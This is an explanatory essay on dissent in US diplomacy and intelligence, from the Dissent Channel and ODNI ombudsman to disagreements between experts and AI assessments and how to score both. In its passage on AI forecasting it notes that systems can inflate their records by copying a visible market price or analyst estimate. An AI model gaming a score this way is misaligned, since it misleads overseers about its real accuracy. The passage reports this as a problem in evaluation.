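Few people write dissent messages. Berndt and Holzer count 404 in the department's retired files, an average of almost nine a year from 1972 to 2017, with a peak of 33 in 1977. The Foreign Service Journal (2011) reports 30 messages in 1977 and a low of two in 2000. At the department's 2017 size, nine messages a year is about one for every 2,800 American employees. The count doesn't show whether those who didn't write were content, had settled their differences in ordinary meetings, or were afraid.

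### Whether the messages change policy

The best-known dissent message did not change US policy. In April 1971, before the State Department's Dissent Channel formally existed, staff at the US consulate in Dacca, East Pakistan, sent a telegram protesting Washington's silence over the Pakistani army's killing of Bengalis. Archer Blood, the consul general, endorsed it. The telegram called the killings "selective genocide" and predicted that a new nation would emerge, and Bangladesh became independent that December. But unknown to Blood, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was using Pakistan as a go-between in his secret approach to China. The department recalled Blood, and his career suffered from then on.

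Blood's staff correctly predicted what would happen but lost the argument over policy. An accurate forecast doesn't settle a policy dispute, and a leader may have reasons that people in the field haven't heard. This can justify overruling Blood, but it doesn't justify punishing him.

A 1992 message on Bosnia is the usual example of success. The Congressional Research Service notes that people have credited the message with helping bring about the 1995 Dayton peace agreement. But the message leaked, and the war went on for three more years, so it is hard to say how much the channel itself contributed.

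A case in Dublin tested the ban on reprisal. In 1994 staff at the US embassy used the channel to oppose a visa for Gerry Adams, the leader of Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA. The ambassador, Jean Kennedy Smith, supported the visa. The inspector general later found that she had retaliated against two of the dissenters, and in 1996 the Secretary of State, Warren Christopher, reprimanded her. She remained ambassador until 1998. So the rule had some force even against a president's appointee, but enforcing it took about two years and the penalty was light.

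In January 2017, about 1,000 employees signed a message against President Trump's ban on travel from seven mostly Muslim countries. It leaked before delivery. The White House spokesman, Sean Spicer, said they should "get with the program" or go. The message doesn't appear to have changed the policy. Kopp argues that a memo with even 50 signatures is sure to leak and then becomes a political statement to the public. A thousand signatures show a Secretary how widespread an objection is, which a single author can't do. But with that many signers, it is impossible to keep the names within a small office, and much of the protection depends on keeping them there.

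*Defending Development* (Parkhomenko, 2026) recounts how a group of Foreign Service officers used the channel in March 2025 to oppose the dismantling of USAID, the US foreign aid agency. They argued that it would damage national security and endanger American staff. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits the message with prompting inquiries in Congress. One of its writers, Eric Burkett, was proud of it "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been". Another, Andrea Capellán, said the Secretary of State had publicly denied that the message existed. The administration dismantled the agency anyway. The diplomats' professional association, not their employer, gave the writers an award for dissent, as it had given Blood in 1971.

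Berndt and Holzer nevertheless maintain that dissent messages have prompted policy reviews, changed timetables and got their senders meetings with the Secretary. Holzer used to oversee the channel, and outsiders can't check these claims because recent messages are still classified. The Congressional Research Service concluded that messages "may rarely impact foreign policy", and Kopp thinks only a handful of the hundreds sent ever affected it.

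The sceptics' sample is also skewed, because the messages that become public tend to criticise a president's most prominent policies, which are the hardest to change. A message that got a sanctions deadline moved would probably stay in the files. Most likely the channel sometimes adjusts a minor decision but almost never reverses a major one. The department could publish the number of messages that led to a change without revealing their contents.

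The duty to reply is probably the channel's most useful feature. A veteran desk officer quoted in the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* admitted not reading embassy cables when busy, but said that a memo requiring a policymaker to tick yes or no made a difference.

### The ombudsman for intelligence analysis

The Dissent Channel handles disagreement over policy, such as whether to grant a visa. Intelligence analysts who disagree about the facts can record their dissent in a footnote to an estimate. The footnote doesn't help if a superior delays the estimate, rewrites it or pressures the author. Under the 2004 intelligence reform law, an analytic ombudsman at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence can counsel analysts, arbitrate, open inquiries and recommend changes.

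The fullest public example of the ombudsman's work is a report that ODNI (2021) sent to the Senate about intelligence on foreign interference in the 2020 election. The ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, had received complaints through his counterparts at three agencies. He interviewed analysts and managers and granted anonymity to those who asked for it.

Zulauf traced much of the dispute to definitions. Analysts working on Russia and those working on China used "influence" and "interference" differently, so they described similar activities in different terms. Leaders asked for changes to make the reports consistent. Some of these changes were probably justified, but the leaders didn't always explain them, and analysts saw them as political.

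Zulauf also found real interference, with pressure coming "from above and below". Nobody would admit to writing a set of talking points from March 2020 that departed from the agencies' agreed view. The acting director held up one memo for weeks, and it went through what looked like politically motivated editing. CIA managers tried to suppress a paper with alternative views on China. They pressed its supporters at the National Intelligence Council to withdraw their support, including officers on loan from the CIA who would later have to return there.

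A separate review of the finished reports found no lack of objectivity, but Zulauf, the ombudsman, explained that signs of interference would be in the editing. An auditor who reads only final reports will therefore miss such interference. Zulauf's own inquiry was also limited. He did not interview the former acting director or aides who had left, because they were no longer within his remit, and his report came out two months after the election. The director accepted his recommendations, which included an express ban on intimidating dissenters through back channels.

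### The assessment of Tren de Aragua

In January 2025 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government had directed a Venezuelan gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. Curlee (2026) writes in *What They Want to Hear* that she passed on the request as a White House official, and that its wording closely matched the legal condition for using the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law.

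The National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025) described the gang as a loose set of local cells whose leaders had benefited from permissive conditions in Venezuela. The Council concluded that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had not directed the gang to enter the United States, which undercut the US administration's case in court.

Joe Kent, the acting chief of staff to the intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, asked the analysts to "rethink" the assessment. CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* says such a request can be legitimate or political. One practical test is whether the request gives the analysts something to check, such as a missed report or an unstated assumption, or names only the preferred answer.

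According to Curlee, the Council's acting chair held firm and Gabbard had him escorted out of the building. She removed the Council's top two officials in May 2025. Joaquin Castro, a Democratic congressman, said in *Congressman Castro Statement on Director Gabbard's Firing of Top Two Officials* (2025) that she had fired them "for telling the truth". Castro and Curlee are both critics of the administration, which says it is restoring objectivity. Whatever the motive, other analysts saw colleagues lose their jobs after refusing to change an unwelcome answer.

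The usual protections for dissent did not fit this case. Footnotes preserve a minority view, but the unwelcome conclusion here was the Council's own. The ombudsman works in the director's office, which Curlee compares to a complaint box held by the perpetrator. She proposes that Congress let the ombudsman report directly to its intelligence committees and require written notice before anyone removes the ombudsman. She would also make appeals over security clearances binding, because an agency head can currently ignore the appeal panel and an analyst can't work without a clearance.

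### Both systems in 2026

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) shrank sharply in 2026. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) reports that Bill Pulte, who became acting director after Gabbard resigned, dismissed at least 21 career staff from the National Intelligence Council. A source told CBS News that the people removed in June had no tasks or outdated ones (*ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*, 2026). By late July Pulte was claiming a staff cut of about 30% within weeks. The Senate then confirmed Jay Clayton as director by 51 votes to 47 (Roll Call, *Jay Clayton confirmed as director of national intelligence*, 2026). Cuts on this scale leave fewer people to hear a dissent and give those who remain a reason to keep quiet, though they don't prove reprisal.

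The State Department's *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026) still mentions the Dissent Channel. But in the department's *Office of the Secretary of State* (2025), the manual's entries for the two offices that run and monitor the channel contain only a note that they are under review. The offices may still be operating, but an employee can no longer look up their duties there.

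Diplomats may be afraid to use the channel. AlterNet, summarising a Politico report, describes fear of voicing even basic policy disagreements at many posts, and a promotion system that considers whether officials have shown "fidelity" to the administration's goals. Such a criterion could penalise dissenters even if nobody mentions their dissent messages. *Shrinking diplomatic workforce fears career expertise being sidelined by political leadership* (Heckman, 2026) reports that about 97% of respondents to a survey by the diplomats' association said morale at their workplace had declined. Unhappy members may have been more likely to answer, and low morale has many causes besides fear.

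### Orders to follow an AI assessment

Neither system was designed for disagreements with AI, but an employee told to follow an AI assessment they think is wrong has similar needs. First, they need to know where to take their objection, which depends on what it is about.

| Objection | Example | Who should hear it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | "The model confused two firms with the same name" | An adjudicator who didn't make the first decision and can reopen it |
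| The policy is wrong | "We shouldn't use this model on handwritten manifests" | A senior official outside the office that runs the model, with a deadline for a written reply |
| Someone interfered | "My manager told me to change my first estimate to match the model's" | An ombudsman who doesn't report to that manager's superiors |

An objection to a single answer often can't wait six to twelve weeks. US forces would have boarded the ship in the false cargo report long before a reply arrived. Before an action that can't be undone, the organisation could let the expert on the case demand a short pause while someone uninvolved checks the source. Pauses can also do harm, for example by letting a ship sail away, so each should expire after a fixed time unless the check finds a problem.

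An order to accept the AI's answer should be in writing, with the name of whoever gave it. Zulauf recommended clear written instructions instead of verbal ones such as "ODNI says to do it this way". As an example of what can happen without them, Curlee describes a general in Baghdad in 2005 who sat down at her laptop and deleted a graph showing that attacks were rising, an hour before he was due to speak to the president. She printed the new version. A locked first entry would have preserved the graph, but the president still wouldn't have seen it.

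The employee should also be able to keep their name off a judgment they reject. The report can attribute the estimate to the AI system and name the manager who adopted it. If the employee has to sign, readers will think a person independently reached the same conclusion.

Software records make it harder to keep dissent confidential. A manager can use a log of who disagreed with the AI, and when, to list the most frequent dissenters. An employee who drafts a complaint with the office chatbot may leave a copy in its records. The organisation should therefore keep complaints in a separate system and restrict who can search the log by name.

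### Blame for overriding the AI

Staff may also be blamed for overriding an AI that turns out to have been right. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, an adjudicator overruled the AI 90 times, rightly in 60 cases and wrongly in 30. That left 70 wrong answers, 30 from the wrong overrides and 40 from AI errors that the adjudicator accepted. If the organisation punishes only wrong overrides, the adjudicator can avoid all punishment by never overruling the AI, even though this would raise the number of wrong answers from 70 to 100.

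The same reasoning works for a single case. Let $p$ be the probability that the AI is wrong, $B_o$ the blame for a wrong override and $B_a$ the blame for wrongly accepting the AI's answer. An employee who wants only to avoid blame will override when

$$p > \frac{B_o}{B_o + B_a}.$$

If wrongly overriding the AI and wrongly following it bring equal blame, the employee overrides when the AI is more likely wrong than right, which is also best for accuracy on a yes-or-no question. If a wrong override brings four times as much blame, the employee waits until the AI is at least 80% likely to be wrong, which encourages rubber-stamping. After a public scare about AI, wrongly following it may bring four times as much blame instead. The employee will then override whenever the AI is more than 20% likely to be wrong, and most of those overrides could be mistakes.

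The organisation can reduce this distortion by asking, for both kinds of mistake, what the person knew at the time, what they checked, and whether they recorded a reason. Protection shouldn't extend to carelessness. If someone rejects an AI assessment without opening the file, a manager can fairly object even if the answer was right. A poor record over many cases may also justify giving someone less freedom to override, but the organisation should set the standard for that before a dispute arises, or a manager can use it as a pretext for punishing dissent.

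The case for these measures is inferred from how people respond to blame. None of the field studies of judges, hiring managers or child-welfare staff described earlier tested whether protecting staff from reprisal made their overrides more accurate.

### Objections from an AI system

An AI system has no career at risk, so it won't soften an estimate the way an analyst might if they had to return to the CIA after a posting. Its estimate may still lean toward the view of whoever is using it. But nobody is required to argue for an AI assessment after it is rejected. An analyst who loses an argument can come back a week later with a new report, whereas a rejected AI assessment may stay in the log until someone thinks to run the model again.

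Until the date set for checking the decision, a named person can rerun the model when new documents arrive and reopen the case if the model's estimate, or the new evidence, would now change the decision. Getting the same answer from the same documents is not a reason to reopen the case.

Managers can also suppress a model's assessments more easily than an analyst's. The removal of the two officials at the National Intelligence Council made news, but a manager can reword a model's instructions or switch to another model with hardly anyone noticing. If someone asks for such a change during a dispute, it should require approval from a person with no stake in that dispute.

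Developers publish some guidance on how their models should disagree. OpenAI's *Model Spec* says its models should push back politely when a request conflicts with established principles or seems to go against the user's interests, but respect the user's final decision. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models allows them to disagree with those instructing them, including Anthropic, by raising concerns, proposing alternatives or declining to take part. It rules out deception and sabotage as forms of protest. Claude may also report a concern through a channel designated by someone with the authority to do so.

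This guidance is mostly about objections to instructions. An organisation still has to decide whether a model may reopen a factual question after a decision, and who receives the objection. For example, a model drafting a report from the official 30% estimate could add a note to the adjudicator that a new document in the file supports the rejected 70% estimate. The organisation would need to limit such notes to cases where the decision might change. Otherwise, a model working on thousands of cases could send more objections in a day than the 404 in the Dissent Channel's retired files.

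## Checking afterwards who was right

An organisation can't know how much weight to give an expert or an AI system unless it records how often each has been right. It needs a separate count for disagreements, because those are the cases in which somebody has to choose, and overall accuracy doesn't show how often each is right in them. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the AI is right on 90% and the expert on 85%, but the AI is right in anywhere from 61% to 75% of their disagreements, depending on how many errors they share.

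For each disagreement, the organisation needs a record of the two locked first estimates, the answer it would have used without a review, the answer it did use, and what happened. Someone who hasn't seen the estimates should decide what happened, because many outcomes are open to dispute.

### Scoring probabilities

When both sides give probabilities, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

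$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Here are five invented disagreements.

| Event | Expert | AI | Happened? | Expert's squared error | AI's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The air force extends a runway by December | 30% | 70% | No | 0.09 | 0.49 |
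| A general keeps his post until June | 80% | 40% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| A ceasefire collapses within a month | 20% | 60% | No | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Two countries sign a trade deal by March | 90% | 40% | No | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| A central bank raises interest rates in May | 10% | 60% | Yes | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| **Brier score** | | | | **0.358** | **0.306** |

The expert was on the right side of 50% in three cases and the AI in two. The AI still has the better score because the expert was very sure in both cases they got wrong. Averaging the two estimates in each case would have scored 0.283, better than either one's score. That is still worse than answering 50% every time, but disagreements tend to be hard cases.

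Squaring the errors also gives forecasters a reason to be honest, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains. If an analyst believes that an event is 70% likely and says so, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Claiming 100% would worsen it to 0.30.

Five cases prove very little. If the central bank had left interest rates unchanged, the expert would have scored 0.198 and the AI 0.346, reversing their ranking.

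### How many cases it takes

Suppose the AI really is right in 61% of its disagreements with the expert. After five disagreements, there is a 29% chance that the expert has been right more often. After ten, that chance is 14%, with another 19% chance of a tie. After 100, the chance that the expert is ahead is below 1%.

Ruling out luck takes somewhat more. A rough formula for the number of cases is

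$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

where $d$ is one side's average advantage per case and $s$ is the standard deviation of that advantage, meaning how much it varies from case to case. With that many cases, an organisation has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For yes-or-no answers, it can count +1 when the side it is testing was right and −1 when that side was wrong.

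| What the organisation wants to know | $d$ | $s$ | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the AI right more often than the expert, if its true share is 61% of disagreements? | 0.227 | 0.974 | About 145 disagreements |
| Do overrides help, if two in three are right? | 0.333 | 0.943 | About 63 overrides |
| Do overrides help, if 55% are right? | 0.100 | 0.995 | About 780 overrides |

The adjudicator in the earlier example overruled the AI 90 times in 1,000 cases. At that rate, an office with ten cases a week would need about 70 weeks to collect 63 overrides. It may need longer, because the formula assumes that the cases are independent, and twenty questions about the same war may provide only as much information as two or three independent ones.

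### What intelligence services learned by scoring themselves

*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts. A Canadian government unit is the best-known exception. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 of the unit's analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts attached numbers to their forecasts in internal versions of their reports but left them out of the finished ones. Two experts from outside the unit judged the outcomes and agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both checked.

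The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074. That score has three parts:

$$0.074 = 0.240 - 0.182 + 0.016$$

The 0.240 is the score for giving the events' overall frequency as every forecast. The 0.182 is the analysts' credit for distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and the 0.016 is their penalty for imperfect calibration.

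The forecasters were mostly underconfident. Changing their 75% forecasts to 90% and their 90% forecasts to 100%, with similar changes elsewhere on the scale, cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. Mandel and Barnes tested this correction on the same forecasts they had fitted it to, so it would probably help less with new ones. They advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before trying anything similar.

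The analysts may have done well partly because of which judgments the researchers could score. Only 39% of the 3,881 judgments in the reports reached the main analysis. Most of the rest were explanations of events, or forecasts that were conditional, gave no numerical probability, or had an unclear outcome. Treating the forecasts without a numerical probability as 50% raises the Brier score only to 0.097, but the explanations can't be adjusted for in this way.

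Easy questions also produce good scores. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) worried about "apple-orange comparisons" between these results and earlier research in which experts did much worse. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up study of 2,013 forecasts, again found good calibration with some underconfidence, and no evidence that easy topics were the main reason. An organisation can avoid this problem by scoring its experts and its AI on the same questions.

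Forecasts in US intelligence reports were less accurate than a prediction market in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018). The researchers turned statements from 41 reports into 99 questions and posted them on a prediction market inside the US intelligence agencies. Participants bet points, not money, on whether events would happen, and the price served as a probability. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each report implied. These estimates were off by 42 percentage points on average, and the market's prices by 30. When the reports implied a chance of around 70%, the event happened in only 8 of 24 cases.

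It is unclear how much of this was due to the reports. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the readers' estimates of what the report implied differed by 50 points or more. Readers who were good forecasters also tended to find accurate forecasts in the reports, so the study partly measured the readers' own skill. The readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's on the Brier score. The study therefore gives only weak evidence for replacing analysts with a market. It is strong evidence that an organisation can't reliably score a report that doesn't contain numbers.

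In 37 instances in the study, a reader moved their estimate away from the report's forecast, and in 32 of those the estimate became more accurate. The readers had apparently used the report's evidence to reject its conclusion. Experts may be able to override an AI assessment in the same way if it sets out its evidence, though this result comes from only five people.

### Grading the method instead of the result

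An organisation can grade how analysts reached a judgment without waiting to see whether it was right. US evaluators rate intelligence reports on nine standards from Directive 203, such as describing sources properly and considering alternatives. They score eight of the standards from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). For the ninth, accuracy, they record only whether the judgments are unclear, conditional or unconditional, so a report with top marks can still be wrong.

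*Better Together* (Marcoci et al., 2019) found that one person's grade for a report poorly predicted another's, but that the combined grades of three people working independently were reasonably reliable. The graders thought the scale encouraged box-ticking, with tired graders rewarding a report for listing its assumptions without asking whether they were the important ones. *ODNI as an Analytic Ombudsman* (2018), by some of the same researchers, found that grades on this scale broadly matched those of experts who used a different method. However, both methods could still favour reports that turn out to be wrong.

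Box-ticking is a bigger risk with AI, since a language model can add a tidy paragraph on alternatives to any conclusion. If an organisation grades its experts and its AI this way, it should hide from the graders who wrote what. Where it knows the outcome, it should also check whether the better-graded judgments were right more often. Grades are most useful when the outcome will never be known, but they can also help distinguish a sound judgment from a lucky one.

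### AI forecasters against expert forecasters

On public questions, the best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the humans did better. The bots scored −20.03 over 93 questions in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 over 99 questions in spring 2026. In summer 2026, they scored −0.26, a gap that could easily be due to chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

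About 100 questions were enough to show who was better in 2025, but not in spring 2026. The 95% confidence interval for the 2025 score ran from −28.63 to −11.41, so the people were clearly ahead. The interval for spring 2026 ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which includes zero. In that season the people did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

Individual professionals still have a slight edge over the bots. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots did not help the AI team, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. An organisation that combines estimates from several models should therefore leave out the weak ones.

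The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and ForecastBench is the institute's continuing test of AI forecasts. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it needs a statistical adjustment to compare them with those of newer AI systems, which answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to relying on such an old human baseline. Good Judgment sells forecasting services, but the institute itself acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

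Some AI systems may also get part of their score from other forecasters' predictions. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and contestants can see an earlier price. Dominus calculated in *The Copier Line* (2026) that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price and that none demonstrably beat it. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and repeating the price scores about 71. The superforecasters saw the price too. Similarly, a model that can see an analyst's estimate may build an impressive record by staying close to it.

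Beating a good market price is hard for anyone. *Foresight Arena* (2026) puts the possible advantage over such a price at about 0.01–0.03 Brier points. If the advantage varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, confirming an average advantage of 0.02 requires nearly 800 questions, according to the formula above.

The professionals in these contests are generalists working from public information. An analyst with classified reports and ten years' experience with one country may be more or less accurate, so an office still needs its own record. Also, even if people and an AI are equally accurate on average, one may still be right more often when they disagree widely.

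### When the outcome is missing or misleading

Organisers of a contest can discard questions they can't resolve. An intelligence office that does the same distorts its record of who was right, because the way a disagreement was settled may be the reason its outcome is missing.

Suppose the AI flags 100 cargoes that the expert considers harmless. The navy inspects 40 of the ships and finds banned goods on 20. The navy probably chose the most suspicious ships, so this 50% rate is a misleading guide to how often the AI was right across all 100. Without knowing what was on the other 60, the organisation can say only that the AI was right in 20 to 80 cases. If customs officers inspect 12 of those 60 at random and find banned goods on one, the best estimate is five such ships among the 60 and 25 among the 100, though an estimate based on one find is very uncertain.

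A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. If an agency puts the chance of an attack at 80%, the threatened country reinforces its border and no attack comes, the forecast gets a poor score of 0.64. The warning may have prevented the attack, or the enemy may never have planned one. Counting all such warnings as errors would discourage useful ones, but excusing them all would mean that none could be found wrong. A partial remedy is to also forecast earlier steps that the response is less likely to affect, such as whether the other side will call up reservists by 1 May. The organisation can then calculate its scores with and without cases where its own actions may have changed the outcome.

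Many judgments are too vague to score. Stastny and Lehner give the example of a report that a country will be "more at risk of widespread internal violence". They turned this into a question about whether two groups would clash before a fixed date, with at least 100 deaths within a week and at least 10 on each side. Anyone can check the answer, but a clash that killed 90 people would not count. Several short-term questions like this, called indicators, give a fairer picture than one and can produce results within weeks. Accuracy on three-week questions may not carry over to two-year questions, so the office should also score its long-term forecasts when they come due.

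A supplier may replace an AI model before anyone has built up a record for it, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with human experts. ForecastBench takes 50 days to give a new system a full ranking, even with hundreds of questions. The old model's record may be a poor guide to the new one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports a Brier score of 0.117 for a leading model from October 2024 and 0.102 for one tested a year later.

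An office can save time by running a new model on its old cases. It should give the model only the documents that were on file then and turn off web search. It should choose cases whose outcome became known after the model's training data ended, or never became public. Telling a model to ignore what it knows about the outcome is unlikely to be enough. The test should include cases where the old model agreed with the expert, since the new model may well disagree.

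### Testing the expert and the AI together

Separate records for the expert and the AI don't show how well they do together. In *The Devil You Don't Know*, published by the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) recommends that managers both reduce the AI's error rate and improve the accuracy of people using it. Hood's experiments found two effects that a test of the AI alone would have missed. Experienced professionals were more accurate when they could choose how much explanation the AI gave, whichever level they chose, and people who didn't consider themselves experts accepted the AI's recommendations more often when the format kept changing.

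Asking staff how they use the AI is a poor substitute for a test. The professionals said they relied on the AI more when it explained its recommendations more fully, but their actual reliance didn't increase.

An office can test its procedure on old cases with known outcomes. Some analysts get only the file, others follow the full procedure with the AI assessment, and the AI answers alone. If the full procedure isn't more accurate than the better of the other two, the office is spending time on reviews that don't improve its answers. It should repeat the test after a major change to the model or the screen layout.

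### Figures for a supervisor

A supervisor can monitor the procedure with six figures. The values below come from the earlier example with independent errors, except for the number of changed decisions, which is newly invented.

| Figure | Value in the example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 220 of 1,000 cases (22%) | A sudden fall may mean that experts are copying the AI |
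| Override rate | 90 of 220 disagreements (41%) | Near zero, it suggests rubber-stamping; near 100%, reflexive override |
| Accuracy on disagreements | AI 61%, expert 39%, final answer 75% | How much weight each side deserves, and whether the procedure beats both |
| Overrides that were right | 60 of 90 (67%) | Above half, reviews beat always accepting the AI's answer |
| Reviews that changed a decision | 50 of 220 (23%) | How often the reviews affect what the organisation does |
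| Cases with a known outcome | All 1,000 | How far to trust the accuracy figures; a real office will have far fewer |

The override rate is the easiest of these measures to collect and probably the easiest to misread. It could stay at 41% after an institution adopts a better model, even if only 40 of the 90 overrides are now right and the reviews do more harm than good.

Many reviews will change an estimate without moving it across the threshold for action. Reviews can be worthwhile even if they rarely change a decision, since preventing one mistaken boarding of a ship could justify hundreds of reviews that didn't change one.

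Disagreement and override rates are available every week, but accuracy figures may take a year or more. Supervisors will be tempted to set targets for the rates they can see, but staff can meet an override target by overruling the AI in cases that don't matter. If the override rate suddenly jumps or falls, the supervisor would learn more by reading twenty of the files.
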